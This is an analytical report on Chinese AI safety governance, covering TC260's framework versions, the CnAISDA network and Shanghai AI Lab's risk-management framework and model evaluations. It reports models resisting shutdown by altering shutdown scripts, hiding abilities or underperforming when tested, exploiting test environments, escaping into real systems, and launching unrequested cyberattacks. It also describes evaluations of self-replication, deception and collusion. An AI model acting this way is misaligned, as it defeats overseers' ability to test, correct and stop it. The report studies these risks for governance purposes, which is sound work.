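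TC260 also adopted a new principle, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". According to an appendix on trustworthy AI, this means people should keep the final decision at critical stages and, in "extreme situations", be able to use circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically, or "one-click control". Both measures help only if someone has set them up in advance and the system cannot interfere with them.

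The passages on weapons also became more specific. Sheehan and Singer call them perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it some knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warns that extremists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. The proposed countermeasure, removing sensitive material from the training data, does not fully address this, because a model could still find and explain a paper on nerve agents that it was not trained on.

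Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warns that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its countermeasure is to better assess how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it doesn't address malicious models, because criminals can retrain a model that has no flaws.

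Chinese authorities publish expert explanations of documents like this framework. In his explanation of version 2.0, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, listed extreme risks among the most important updates. He wrote that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations, and gave as examples the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. In China Daily, he instead stressed that the framework brought China closer to international ideas such as trustworthy AI and "AI for good".

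Hong did not speak for the CAC, and Sheehan and Singer caution that such commentaries are an imperfect guide to later rules. But his was one of the explanations written to help Chinese readers interpret the document, and in it he told them to take extreme risks seriously.

There is some evidence that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for foreign readers, in which case its passages on catastrophe might be little more than diplomacy. The first two versions both came with an official English translation, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 2.0 as a way to advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms.

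Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 during a national cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly meetings a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative. Version 1.0 had also led to Chinese standards by then. Their argument is convincing, so the framework is better evidence of what officials want Chinese developers to think about.

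### Version 3.0 and self-accelerating AI

TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week in Jinan. The Chinese text is about 48 pages long, and an English translation follows it. The drafters updated the framework mainly because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. They mention progress in long-term planning and memory, and products such as personal assistants and phones with built-in agents.

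The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the strongest warning. It says that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that the speed and direction of the technology might go beyond what people can foresee and control.

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI. A model might write some of the code for its successor and run experiments on how to train it. The successor then does the same work faster or better, and the time between generations shrinks. If this went far enough, a framework published once a year would lag well behind the models it describes.

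Some English accounts understate the warning. According to the summary of Thorbecke's (2026) Korea Times column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the framework warns that AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend. The Chinese phrase, *yi xianxian* (已显现), means that it has already appeared. The drafters had treated a leap in intelligence as a possibility in version 2.0, but a year later they treated acceleration as already visible.

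In the preface, however, they write only that the matter needs attention and vigilance, and propose no limit on the use of AI in AI research.

Version 3.0 also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The wording is cautious, and TC260 does not propose any norms itself. The call appears in a long sentence that also makes innovation and development the "first priority". The framework names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a suitable platform for international cooperation more generally.

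Other countries have reasons to respond. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reported that AI safety had returned to the US-China agenda after Anthropic's Mythos model changed expectations about what frontier models could do. Thorbecke wants both countries to slow the race and set up direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. Such channels would be easier to agree on than a full set of norms, and would give Chinese developers more evidence about the behaviour TC260 describes.

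### Models that deceive their testers

Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a future risk. Version 3.0 lists some of the same behaviour among the ordinary flaws of current models, alongside hallucination and weak safety training. According to version 3.0, a model might break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards to complete a task. It might also deceive the people who test it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

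A text box gives cases from industry reports without naming any model or company. Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. Others recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions in order to get a better evaluation. Some also exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real systems.

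The shutdown cases resemble Concordia AI's finding about the DeepSeek model that tried to rewrite its own shutdown script.

Models that deceive their testers are a particular problem for TC260 because its approach relies heavily on testing. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of assessment to state television: companies evaluate their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. These layers protect well against a careless or dishonest company, but less well against a model that behaves safely only when it detects a test, because it could pass all three.

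The drafters write that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluations. The "dynamic" testing that Li also described may partly address this. Testers keep changing the content, scope and scenarios, according to 央广网. A model would find it harder to recognise an unfamiliar test that looks like normal work, but testers would still need a way to find out whether it had done so.

### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

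Version 3.0 has a separate category for AI's effects on cybersecurity, which lists three risks. First, AI lets people without technical skills launch complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language, and they might build and spread weapons that attack autonomously. Second, defences that rely on fixed rules and known examples may fail against attacks that keep adapting. Third, an AI agent might start an attack that nobody asked for.

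This last risk is the closest to loss of control. For example, a company might ask an agent to collect last month's sales figures from a server that denies it access. The agent should report the problem, but it might instead find a weakness in the server and break in, committing a cyberattack in pursuit of a legitimate goal.

According to TC260, agents are dangerous when they can use networks, run programs and change files, but the limits on their behaviour, their isolation and the monitoring are all too weak. Faulty reasoning can then lead directly to real actions. TC260 says that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken through the limits of their test environments. It adds that the worst cases could cause large-scale security incidents without warning.

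This is a much better account of the risk than a general warning about rogue AI, because a developer can learn from it which permissions create the danger and which safeguards have to fail first. A small company could act on it by giving its agents fewer permissions, without having to decide whether AI might one day seize power.

### Closed and open models

TC260 criticises the safety mechanisms of both closed and open models. A closed model's developer designs the mechanisms alone, so the rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to check. Users cannot adjust these mechanisms, which often distinguish poorly between situations. People can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot update every copy when it finds a fault.

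The framework presents these weaknesses of closed and open models as parallel, but they are not equally serious for catastrophic misuse. A closed developer could largely fix the lack of transparency by letting independent experts examine its safeguards, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Treating the two as parallel also suits China, whose leading developers release many open models while their main American competitors keep theirs closed.

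Version 3.0 is clearer than version 2.0 about the risks of open models. Version 2.0, from 2025, focused mainly on flaws that spread and criminals who train harmful models. Version 3.0 adds that safeguards on open models can be removed and that no update reaches every copy. It does not conclude that a developer should keep the weights of a very dangerous model private. In a China Central Television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen said that version 3.0 calls for stronger management of the open-source ecosystem, which could mean anything from better record-keeping to restrictions on releases.

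TC260's list of risks to computing infrastructure includes flaws that could let someone steal a model's weights or hijack its training.

### Advice for model developers and for agents

The safety advice in version 3.0 has four parts, which cover developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. The framework devotes little space to model developers, who would have to prevent a model from deceiving its testers. Their part of the advice takes up about two pages in Chinese, while the part for users takes up about four. Technical countermeasures to flaws in models, data and infrastructure, which also mostly concern developers, fill about two more pages.

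The framework's central demand is that companies build safety into every step, from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. A developer can also use the list of inherent risks to check whether its safety training has changed the model's behaviour, whether it has recorded where its training data came from, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it trains on synthetic data (data generated by other models), it can check whether errors are building up.

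Agents get far more attention. An appendix on managing their risks is about nine pages long, almost a fifth of the Chinese text and three times the length of the appendix on risk grading. The appendix appeared four months after the government's agent guidelines of May 2026. Wen explained the new emphasis by saying that software used to bring real-world activity into virtual space, whereas agents act in virtual space and change things outside it.

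The main text sorts the dangers of agents into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning, problems with the tools an agent uses, and problems with its memory. Robots and other AI systems with bodies have their own category, which covers risks such as a fault in one machine spreading through a warehouse or a group of drones until the whole system stops working.

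That passage uses *shikong* (失控), the usual Chinese term for loss of control, for a single machine that malfunctions. The framework also uses the word in its principle about keeping AI under human control. As with *anquan*, readers have to work out from context whether a Chinese text means a malfunctioning machine or an AI system that nobody can shut down.

### Grading an agent that runs a power grid

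TC260 wants safeguards to match the level of risk. Assessors grade a system mainly by its application scenario, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Suppose a power company wants an AI agent to run the grid in a city of two million people. The agent forecasts demand, reroutes electricity around faults, and opens and closes switches without an engineer's approval.

| Dimension | The grid agent | Effect on the grade |
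|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | It controls electricity for hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights | Raises it sharply |
| Level of intelligence | It makes plans and carries them out without approval | Raises it; an agent that only gave advice would rank lower |
| Scale of use | It serves two million people | Raises it, and more so if other cities use the same agent |

An assessor would probably put this agent at or near the top of the scale. The exact grade would depend on the sector's regulator, because in version 2.0 TC260 asked regulators to adapt the system to their own fields. For electricity, that would be the National Energy Administration, which might, for instance, put any agent that directly controls switches in the highest class.

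A high grade calls for strong versions of the framework's measures. The company would first test the agent on a simulated grid. TC260 recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new technology under supervision and with limited consequences. The company would then assess the agent itself, have an outside laboratory verify the results, and expect spot checks from the regulator. It would repeat the tests whenever it changed the agent or gave it control of more equipment.

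The four groups of agent risks suggest what to test for. Someone might steal a maintenance worker's login and use it to give the agent orders. If told to prevent overloads, the agent might cut off a district that includes a hospital. A sensor might send it false readings, or an attacker might plant a false record in its memory so that it treats a healthy power line as broken.

During normal operation, an engineer would have to approve any action that could leave many people without power, because version 2.0 reserves the final decision at critical stages for humans. The company would also need a switch that takes the agent offline and returns the grid to conventional controls. Given the cases in version 3.0, the agent should have no access to the program that runs this switch. Finally, the company would need monitoring, early warnings and an emergency plan.

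The company could also lower the grade by redesigning the agent so that it only recommended actions and engineers carried them out. The agent would then rank lower on intelligence and need fewer safeguards. Responses to faults would be slower, so the company would have to decide whether the faster responses of an agent that acts on its own were worth the extra risk.

The method works well here because the agent has one job in one place. It works less well for the general-purpose model inside the agent, which might also write school essays, control a factory and help someone study viruses. The model's developer cannot know every scenario or how many people will use it, especially after publishing the weights. TC260's priorities for 2026 refer to the grading of AI *applications*, which fits the method better. It would be more useful for a model's developer to assess whether the model can give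 serious help with a biological weapon, but the three dimensions do not supply a threshold for that.

### How much the concern about control counts

The framework can be read as a sign that Chinese experts are worried about losing control of AI. All three versions discuss the subject, each more specifically than the last. The first two text boxes in version 3.0 are about models that act on their own, and the drafters include threats to human survival among the risks that call for timely action. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported on the day of the release that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic.

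The framework can also be read as a long list of risks in which loss of control is one entry. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, including falling demand for labour and the loss of independent learning. Version 3.0 lists 17 risks in the "inherent" category alone. Only one of these directly concerns a model that acts against people's wishes, while seven concern data. Another is the risk that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips, software and services, which is an important problem for Chinese industry but has little to do with loss of control.

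Content control is also a concern throughout the text. The drafters worry that attackers or bad training data will make models produce illegal information. Sheehan and Singer point out that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change.

Other official work supports this more sceptical reading. A week after version 2.0, TC260 published AI emergency response guidelines that did not explicitly address frontier risks, although Concordia AI thought the same channels could eventually help with them. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank later acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)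 reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

But the number of entries on a subject is a poor measure of how much it worries the drafters, because a list of risks has to include common problems such as biased data. The think tank's ranking also predates version 3.0, which cites models that have already resisted shutdown and broken into real systems. The drafters probably would not have described these cases in such detail if they wanted only to appear responsible.

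The sceptical reading is stronger on what developers have to do. Experts who worried about loss of control got the risk into a document that TC260 published under the CAC's guidance, so safety staff at a Chinese company can cite an official source to their managers. But the three grading dimensions do not specify which test result should stop a release. If a model disabled its shutdown script in one test out of ten and the safety team cited the framework's warning, managers could still justify a release by citing the framework's statement that innovation comes first.

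## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. It describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study AI risks and often test for them. Several of its leading figures have publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. But the association mainly represents China abroad and has done little for Chinese developers beyond what its members were already doing.

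### The launch in Paris

The association held its first event on February 11, 2025, alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. A few days earlier, DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) had found a new website for the association, which was only in English and had many dead links. The site listed ten experts but no director.

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired the launch. He said CnAISDA would represent China in dialogue with safety institutes around the world, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Much of the day was about sharing the benefits of AI. An official from an MIIT laboratory described AI's uses in farming, industry and hospitals. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued that powerful systems should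 pass strict safety checks before deployment, as new drugs must.

The founders also presented six proposals, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints in English and Chinese. The founders wanted the United Nations to be the central forum for AI governance and safety institutes to share what they learn about common risks. They also called for scientific agreement on red lines and for the ability to curb the spread of dangerous models. This last goal is hard to reconcile with releasing model weights openly. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the association in Paris, defended open models in a newspaper article that week. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

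In the English version of their proposals, the founders call for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is weaker here, proposing only early warning of such systems, without thresholds. The AIIA pledge doesn't include thresholds either.

The association's name also differs between English and Chinese. In Chinese it is the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

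### The members and the experts

The association has eight members, none of which is an AI company. The six research members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under MIIT. The latter is a surprising choice because it has done little work on AI and is better known for supporting industry bodies such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative help or represent the development side.

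The network is centred on Tsinghua and uses the university's address and phone number. Andrew Yao, who heads Tsinghua's College of AI, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Fu has been the association's main public voice but does not appear on the website.

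These people believed frontier AI was dangerous before they had any official reason to say so. They also have access to officials, which matters because professors in China often bring policy ideas to the leadership.

### A network compared with an institute

CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, research teams or budget in June 2025, and Singer and colleagues reported no change in a follow-up article for AI Frontiers that October. By contrast, they report that the UK's AI Security Institute began with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The UK institute tests models itself, for example to find out whether they can help a novice carry out a cyberattack.

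Suppose a Chinese company is about to publish the weights of a model that may give serious help with a biological weapon. An institute like Britain's could assign its own staff to test the model. CnAISDA would have to ask a member to test it with the member's own staff and money, and the member could decline.

A network costs little and lets the government avoid choosing a winner among institutions that all claim expertise. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes from existing organisations. CnAISDA's founders mentioned catastrophic risk in their first document, whereas France and India announced their institutes without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

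### How the founders won official backing

Chinese scientists had discussed catastrophic AI risks since at least the late 2010s. In 2021, a committee that Xue chaired for the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In 2023, leading Chinese academics signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI safety summit, where the UK and the United States announced their AI safety institutes.

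When the United States convened an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, China had no equivalent institute and was not among the ten members, although some Chinese experts joined the meetings. It is unclear whether the organisers excluded China or China was not ready, but DigiChina concluded that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. The association's founders could therefore offer the government something it already wanted, a way to take part in these discussions, and this was probably a more persuasive argument in Beijing than the risk of extinction.

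They also had rivals. After the Party called for AI oversight systems in July 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutes, and the operators of several websites claimed to represent a national one. That September, five months before the launch, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the future network's name. The final coalition included most of the strongest institutions but not the Beijing institute that Zeng directs, though he takes part through the Institute of Automation.

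In Paris, the founders said they had government support, but no official confirmed this until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, did so. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the commission might be the backer. Huo's remark fits that guess, but no public document yet sets out which ministry is responsible for CnAISDA or what powers the association has.

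### What it has done for Chinese developers

There is no public record of CnAISDA testing a model. Its members test models under their own names. ChinAI reported, for instance, that CAICT invited companies to register for CAICT's own 2026 safety assessments. Similarly, Shanghai AI Laboratory published its risk framework with Concordia AI rather than with CnAISDA.

The association's guidance to companies consists mainly of the AIIA commitments, a revised version of which it issued in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that month's World AI Conference, lists the five companies that had joined the original 17 signatories by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Moonshot AI was not among them.

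CnAISDA has been more active in bringing people together. On July 18, 2026, it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, with more than 70 participants, some of them from companies. Yao described his team's progress on automating tests of frontier models and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model", according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Maturity models usually grade how well an organisation's procedures work, so this one could eventually show a developer where its safety team falls short. The organisers announced no plan for companies to adopt it.

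That meeting is the only activity by the association itself in 2026 that is easy to find. The association does not appear to have trained company engineers or published its own test results, and its budget and staff figures for the year are not public. Some of its work may happen in private, as the closed-door meeting in Shanghai suggests, but developers who do not take part would learn little from it.

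The association may still matter because it has made some people more prominent. Zhou Bowen, whom it lists among its leaders, now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. CnAISDA doesn't deserve much credit for this, since Zhou was an obvious candidate anyway as director of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Representing China abroad

The association's international work is easier to see than its domestic work. Members of conference delegations from the UK, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India attended the July 2026 meeting, as did science officials from embassies. The association's experts also speak abroad in a personal capacity. In April 2026, Zeng and Xue appeared on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American research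 institute that warns of extinction from AI. Zeng said on the panel that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

Technical cooperation is harder. In March 2025, the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. They can still legally talk to the academy, but the listing is likely to discourage even that, according to AI Frontiers. Singapore has worked with the academy on red-teaming, so joint tests with Chinese institutions are possible, but CnAISDA has not announced any with a foreign institute.

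### The test of July 2025

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues called July's World AI Conference in Shanghai an early test of the association's influence in China. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

CnAISDA had good access at the conference, where it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety. This was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. At the plenary, Huo confirmed government support, and CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu's warning matters more to developers than another from Yao would, because CAICT tests their products.

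Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to the previous year's. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including safety tests that countries would mutually recognise and a system for sharing information about threats. No government body publicly took responsibility for carrying out the plan. The AIIA's revised commitments still had no thresholds, and Concordia AI described the companies' disclosures as relatively generic.

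So the association gained a platform but very little that would change how a company builds or releases a model. Singer and his co-authors similarly wrote in AI Frontiers in October that CnAISDA had so far taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

### Why the government supports it

Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded that the government probably backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions. The association's design supports this view. Its founders launched it in Paris, gave it an English website and described its task as dialogue with foreign institutes. The government would have given it testers and some right to see models before release if it were meant to catch dangerous models at home.

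Chinese leaders also appear to worry about the risks themselves. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety risks, animal epidemics and financial anomalies among the dangers to monitor. At a Politburo study session that April, the leadership called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. At the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control over AI.

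The two motives are difficult to separate. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders paid little attention to the safety of underlying models while those models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she says, China must engage with other countries' fears if it wants to claim global leadership. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

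Carnegie's assessment still looks right for CnAISDA. The leaders' statements show concern about AI, but not that this concern is why the government backed this particular body. The association's lack of resources doesn't prove that Beijing is indifferent to frontier risk either, because the government can use, and has used, TC260 and CAICT for domestic work.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

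China has since put far more diplomatic effort into another body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Li proposed a global organisation of this kind at the 2025 conference, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, in Shanghai, where it is based. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founding members. The organisation is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), though its members pledge to follow the purposes of the UN Charter.

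Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam attended a further signing on July 31 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, making China the first country to ratify it. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation had 38 founding members and was still being set up, Xinhua reported.

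The organisation's stated aims include safety, as its members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But the spokesman said its focus would be practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and Xi had presented it as an answer to the Global South's call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Official accounts of the agreement mention no model tests, red lines or duties for developers. Members could add such measures later, since TC260 names the organisation as a platform for cooperation in version 3.0 of its framework.

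The new organisation's membership may limit what it can do about loss of control. At CnAISDA's launch, the Canadian governance expert Duncan Cass-Beggs argued that managing such extreme risks depends on coordination among the major countries with the most advanced technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees the organisation as an attempt to compete with the United States and get developing countries to use Chinese AI. It could still help those countries test the open-weight models they download.

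CnAISDA has no publicly known role in the organisation. Both grew out of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and CnAISDA held its closed-door meeting in Shanghai two days after the signing. The ministry did not mention CnAISDA in its account of the signing, nor did CnAISDA mention the new organisation in its account of the meeting. If the governments decide to have a safety programme there, CnAISDA's members would be natural candidates to run it.

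## The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Unlike the AIIA pledge and TC260's guidance, the framework describes levels of danger at which a developer should add safeguards and levels at which it should stop. This makes it the closest Chinese research counterpart to a Western frontier safety framework.

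Western companies write such frameworks for their own models, whereas the Shanghai document is advice to other developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes it as an example for these developers to adopt. A company can ignore it without legal consequences, and neither organisation can stop a company from releasing a model.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make every frontier developer maintain a policy of this kind. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, and they argue that testing models against preset thresholds belongs in the first two, prevention and early warning. They compare this testing to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The argument may appeal to officials because TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies already use these four phases, but so far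 the proposal is only an academic recommendation.

### How the method works

A developer starts by identifying risks. On its project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory sorts them into four domains. Misuse covers people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. Accidents happen when an operator makes a mistake or a model misjudges a situation, for example in the control room of a power station. Loss of control can be active, when an AI system undermines the people in charge of it, or passive, when people gradually give up oversight and cannot get it back. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between AI and existing institutions, even if no single model is dangerous. (EU and DeepSeek documents use "systemic risk" more broadly, for frontier AI risk as a whole.)

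The developer then sets red and yellow lines. A red line is an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it and so serves as an early warning. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), version 2.0 of the framework, from July 2026, has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Concordia AI wrote that paper with Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, as a companion to version 2.0.

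Next, the developer analyses how a particular model could cause one of these outcomes, which the laboratory calls E-T-C analysis. The deployment environment (E) is where the model runs and under what rules, including who uses it and who can intervene. The threat source (T) is whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model's own misaligned goals. The enabling capability (C) is the skill that makes the harm possible, judged without additional safeguards. Assessors pay particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which largely determine whether the harm can happen.

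The three parts can change independently. If a hospital connects a chatbot to its patient records, the model's capability stays the same but the environment becomes much riskier.

Developers are supposed to repeat the analysis throughout a model's life. Before training, they can predict dangerous abilities from scaling laws, which describe how performance grows with a model's size and computing power. They test the finished model before release and monitor it afterwards.

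The analysis places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A green model can go into routine use with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards, controlled deployment and special authorisation. If a model is red, the developer suspends deployment, development or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

For yellow models, version 2.0 relies on user identity checks, restrictions on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers deploy it. The company's risk committees and review boards supervise the process.

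### A biological risk, step by step

A biology graduate wants to produce a dangerous pathogen. He has found a laboratory protocol, but his experiments keep failing and he does not know why. An experienced researcher could probably tell him, but asking one would attract attention. A Chinese company is about to launch a chatbot that might be able to tell him instead.

The company's safety team identifies this as a misuse risk. It works out who might try it and what they would lack, which in this case is the ability to troubleshoot.

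Zhang and colleagues quote one of the framework's biological red lines as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This is an outcome in the world, so the team needs a testable warning sign, or yellow line. It might set that line at the point where a model finds mistakes in relevant laboratory procedures about as well as an experienced researcher does.

The team then carries out the E-T-C analysis. The environment is a hosted service with registered accounts, the threat source is someone with basic training and bad intentions, and the bottleneck capability is troubleshooting. The framework recommends measuring capability with tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. The team should test what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, because a user may get around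 the refusals.

In this example, the model explains most failed procedures correctly but cannot plan a whole project, so the team puts it in the yellow zone. The company adds filters for questions about dangerous pathogens and checks the identity of anyone who wants fuller access, such as vaccine researchers. A review board must then authorise the launch. Afterwards, the company watches for people who spread suspicious questions over several accounts. If the next version can guide a novice through the entire process, it is in the red zone and the company doesn't launch it.

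The result would be different if the company planned to publish the weights, since the graduate could then run the model at home without filters or identity checks. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training. The company's engineers would have to retrain a copy to be as dangerous as possible and test it, and the rating could rise from yellow to red as a result.

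### The AI-45° Law

The laboratory says that a principle called the AI-45° Law guides its tests. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper from the laboratory and Tsinghua University, proposed the principle for balancing safety and capability on the way to artificial general intelligence. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a model that improves in both at the same rate moves along a 45-degree line. If a model becomes much better at hacking while its safeguards stay the same, it falls below the line.

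This is a goal rather than a scientific law, since nothing ensures that safety keeps up with capability. It is also hard to measure. Nobody knows how much safer a model has to become to make up for a ten-point gain on a coding test, so two people could draw the line in different places.

The principle suits a government that wants AI to grow quickly and safely, because a developer can satisfy it without slowing down as long as its safety work keeps pace. It doesn't specify what a developer should do when safety falls behind. The developer could spend more on safety or delay its next model, but only a delay would put it at a disadvantage against competitors. The framework is stricter because it requires a developer to stop after a red-zone result, however much the developer has invested in safety.

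### The first results, July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 models available by July 10, 2025. Eight were Chinese: DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and six of Alibaba's Qwen models. The others were four Llama models from Meta, one model from Mistral, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The report omitted some of the strongest Western models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so its results may understate how dangerous frontier models already were.

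The researchers first measured general ability on 12 benchmarks, to see whether stronger models were also riskier. On GAIA, a test of multi-step assistant tasks that often require tools, scores ranged from 4.9 for the smallest Llama model to 61.2 for o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.3.

They then tested models for danger in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, but many were in the yellow zone for at least one area. The table also shows what changed in the laboratory's February 2026 update.

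| Area | What the July 2025 tests covered | Zones in July 2025 | What the February 2026 update added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges and attacks without human help | All green | 17 more complex scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risk | Laboratory troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Nothing |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow | Newer models and training against manipulation |
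| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure and hiding abilities | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Dishonesty learned from bad training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | All green | Agents that pick up unsafe habits |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of termination |
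| Collusion | Groups of agents that commit fraud | No zone | Nothing |

The cyber tests had two parts. The first measured how much a model could help a human attacker, using capture-the-flag challenges in which the model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In the second, the model had to work without help, from looking for a weakness to writing code that exploited it. All 18 models stayed below the yellow line.

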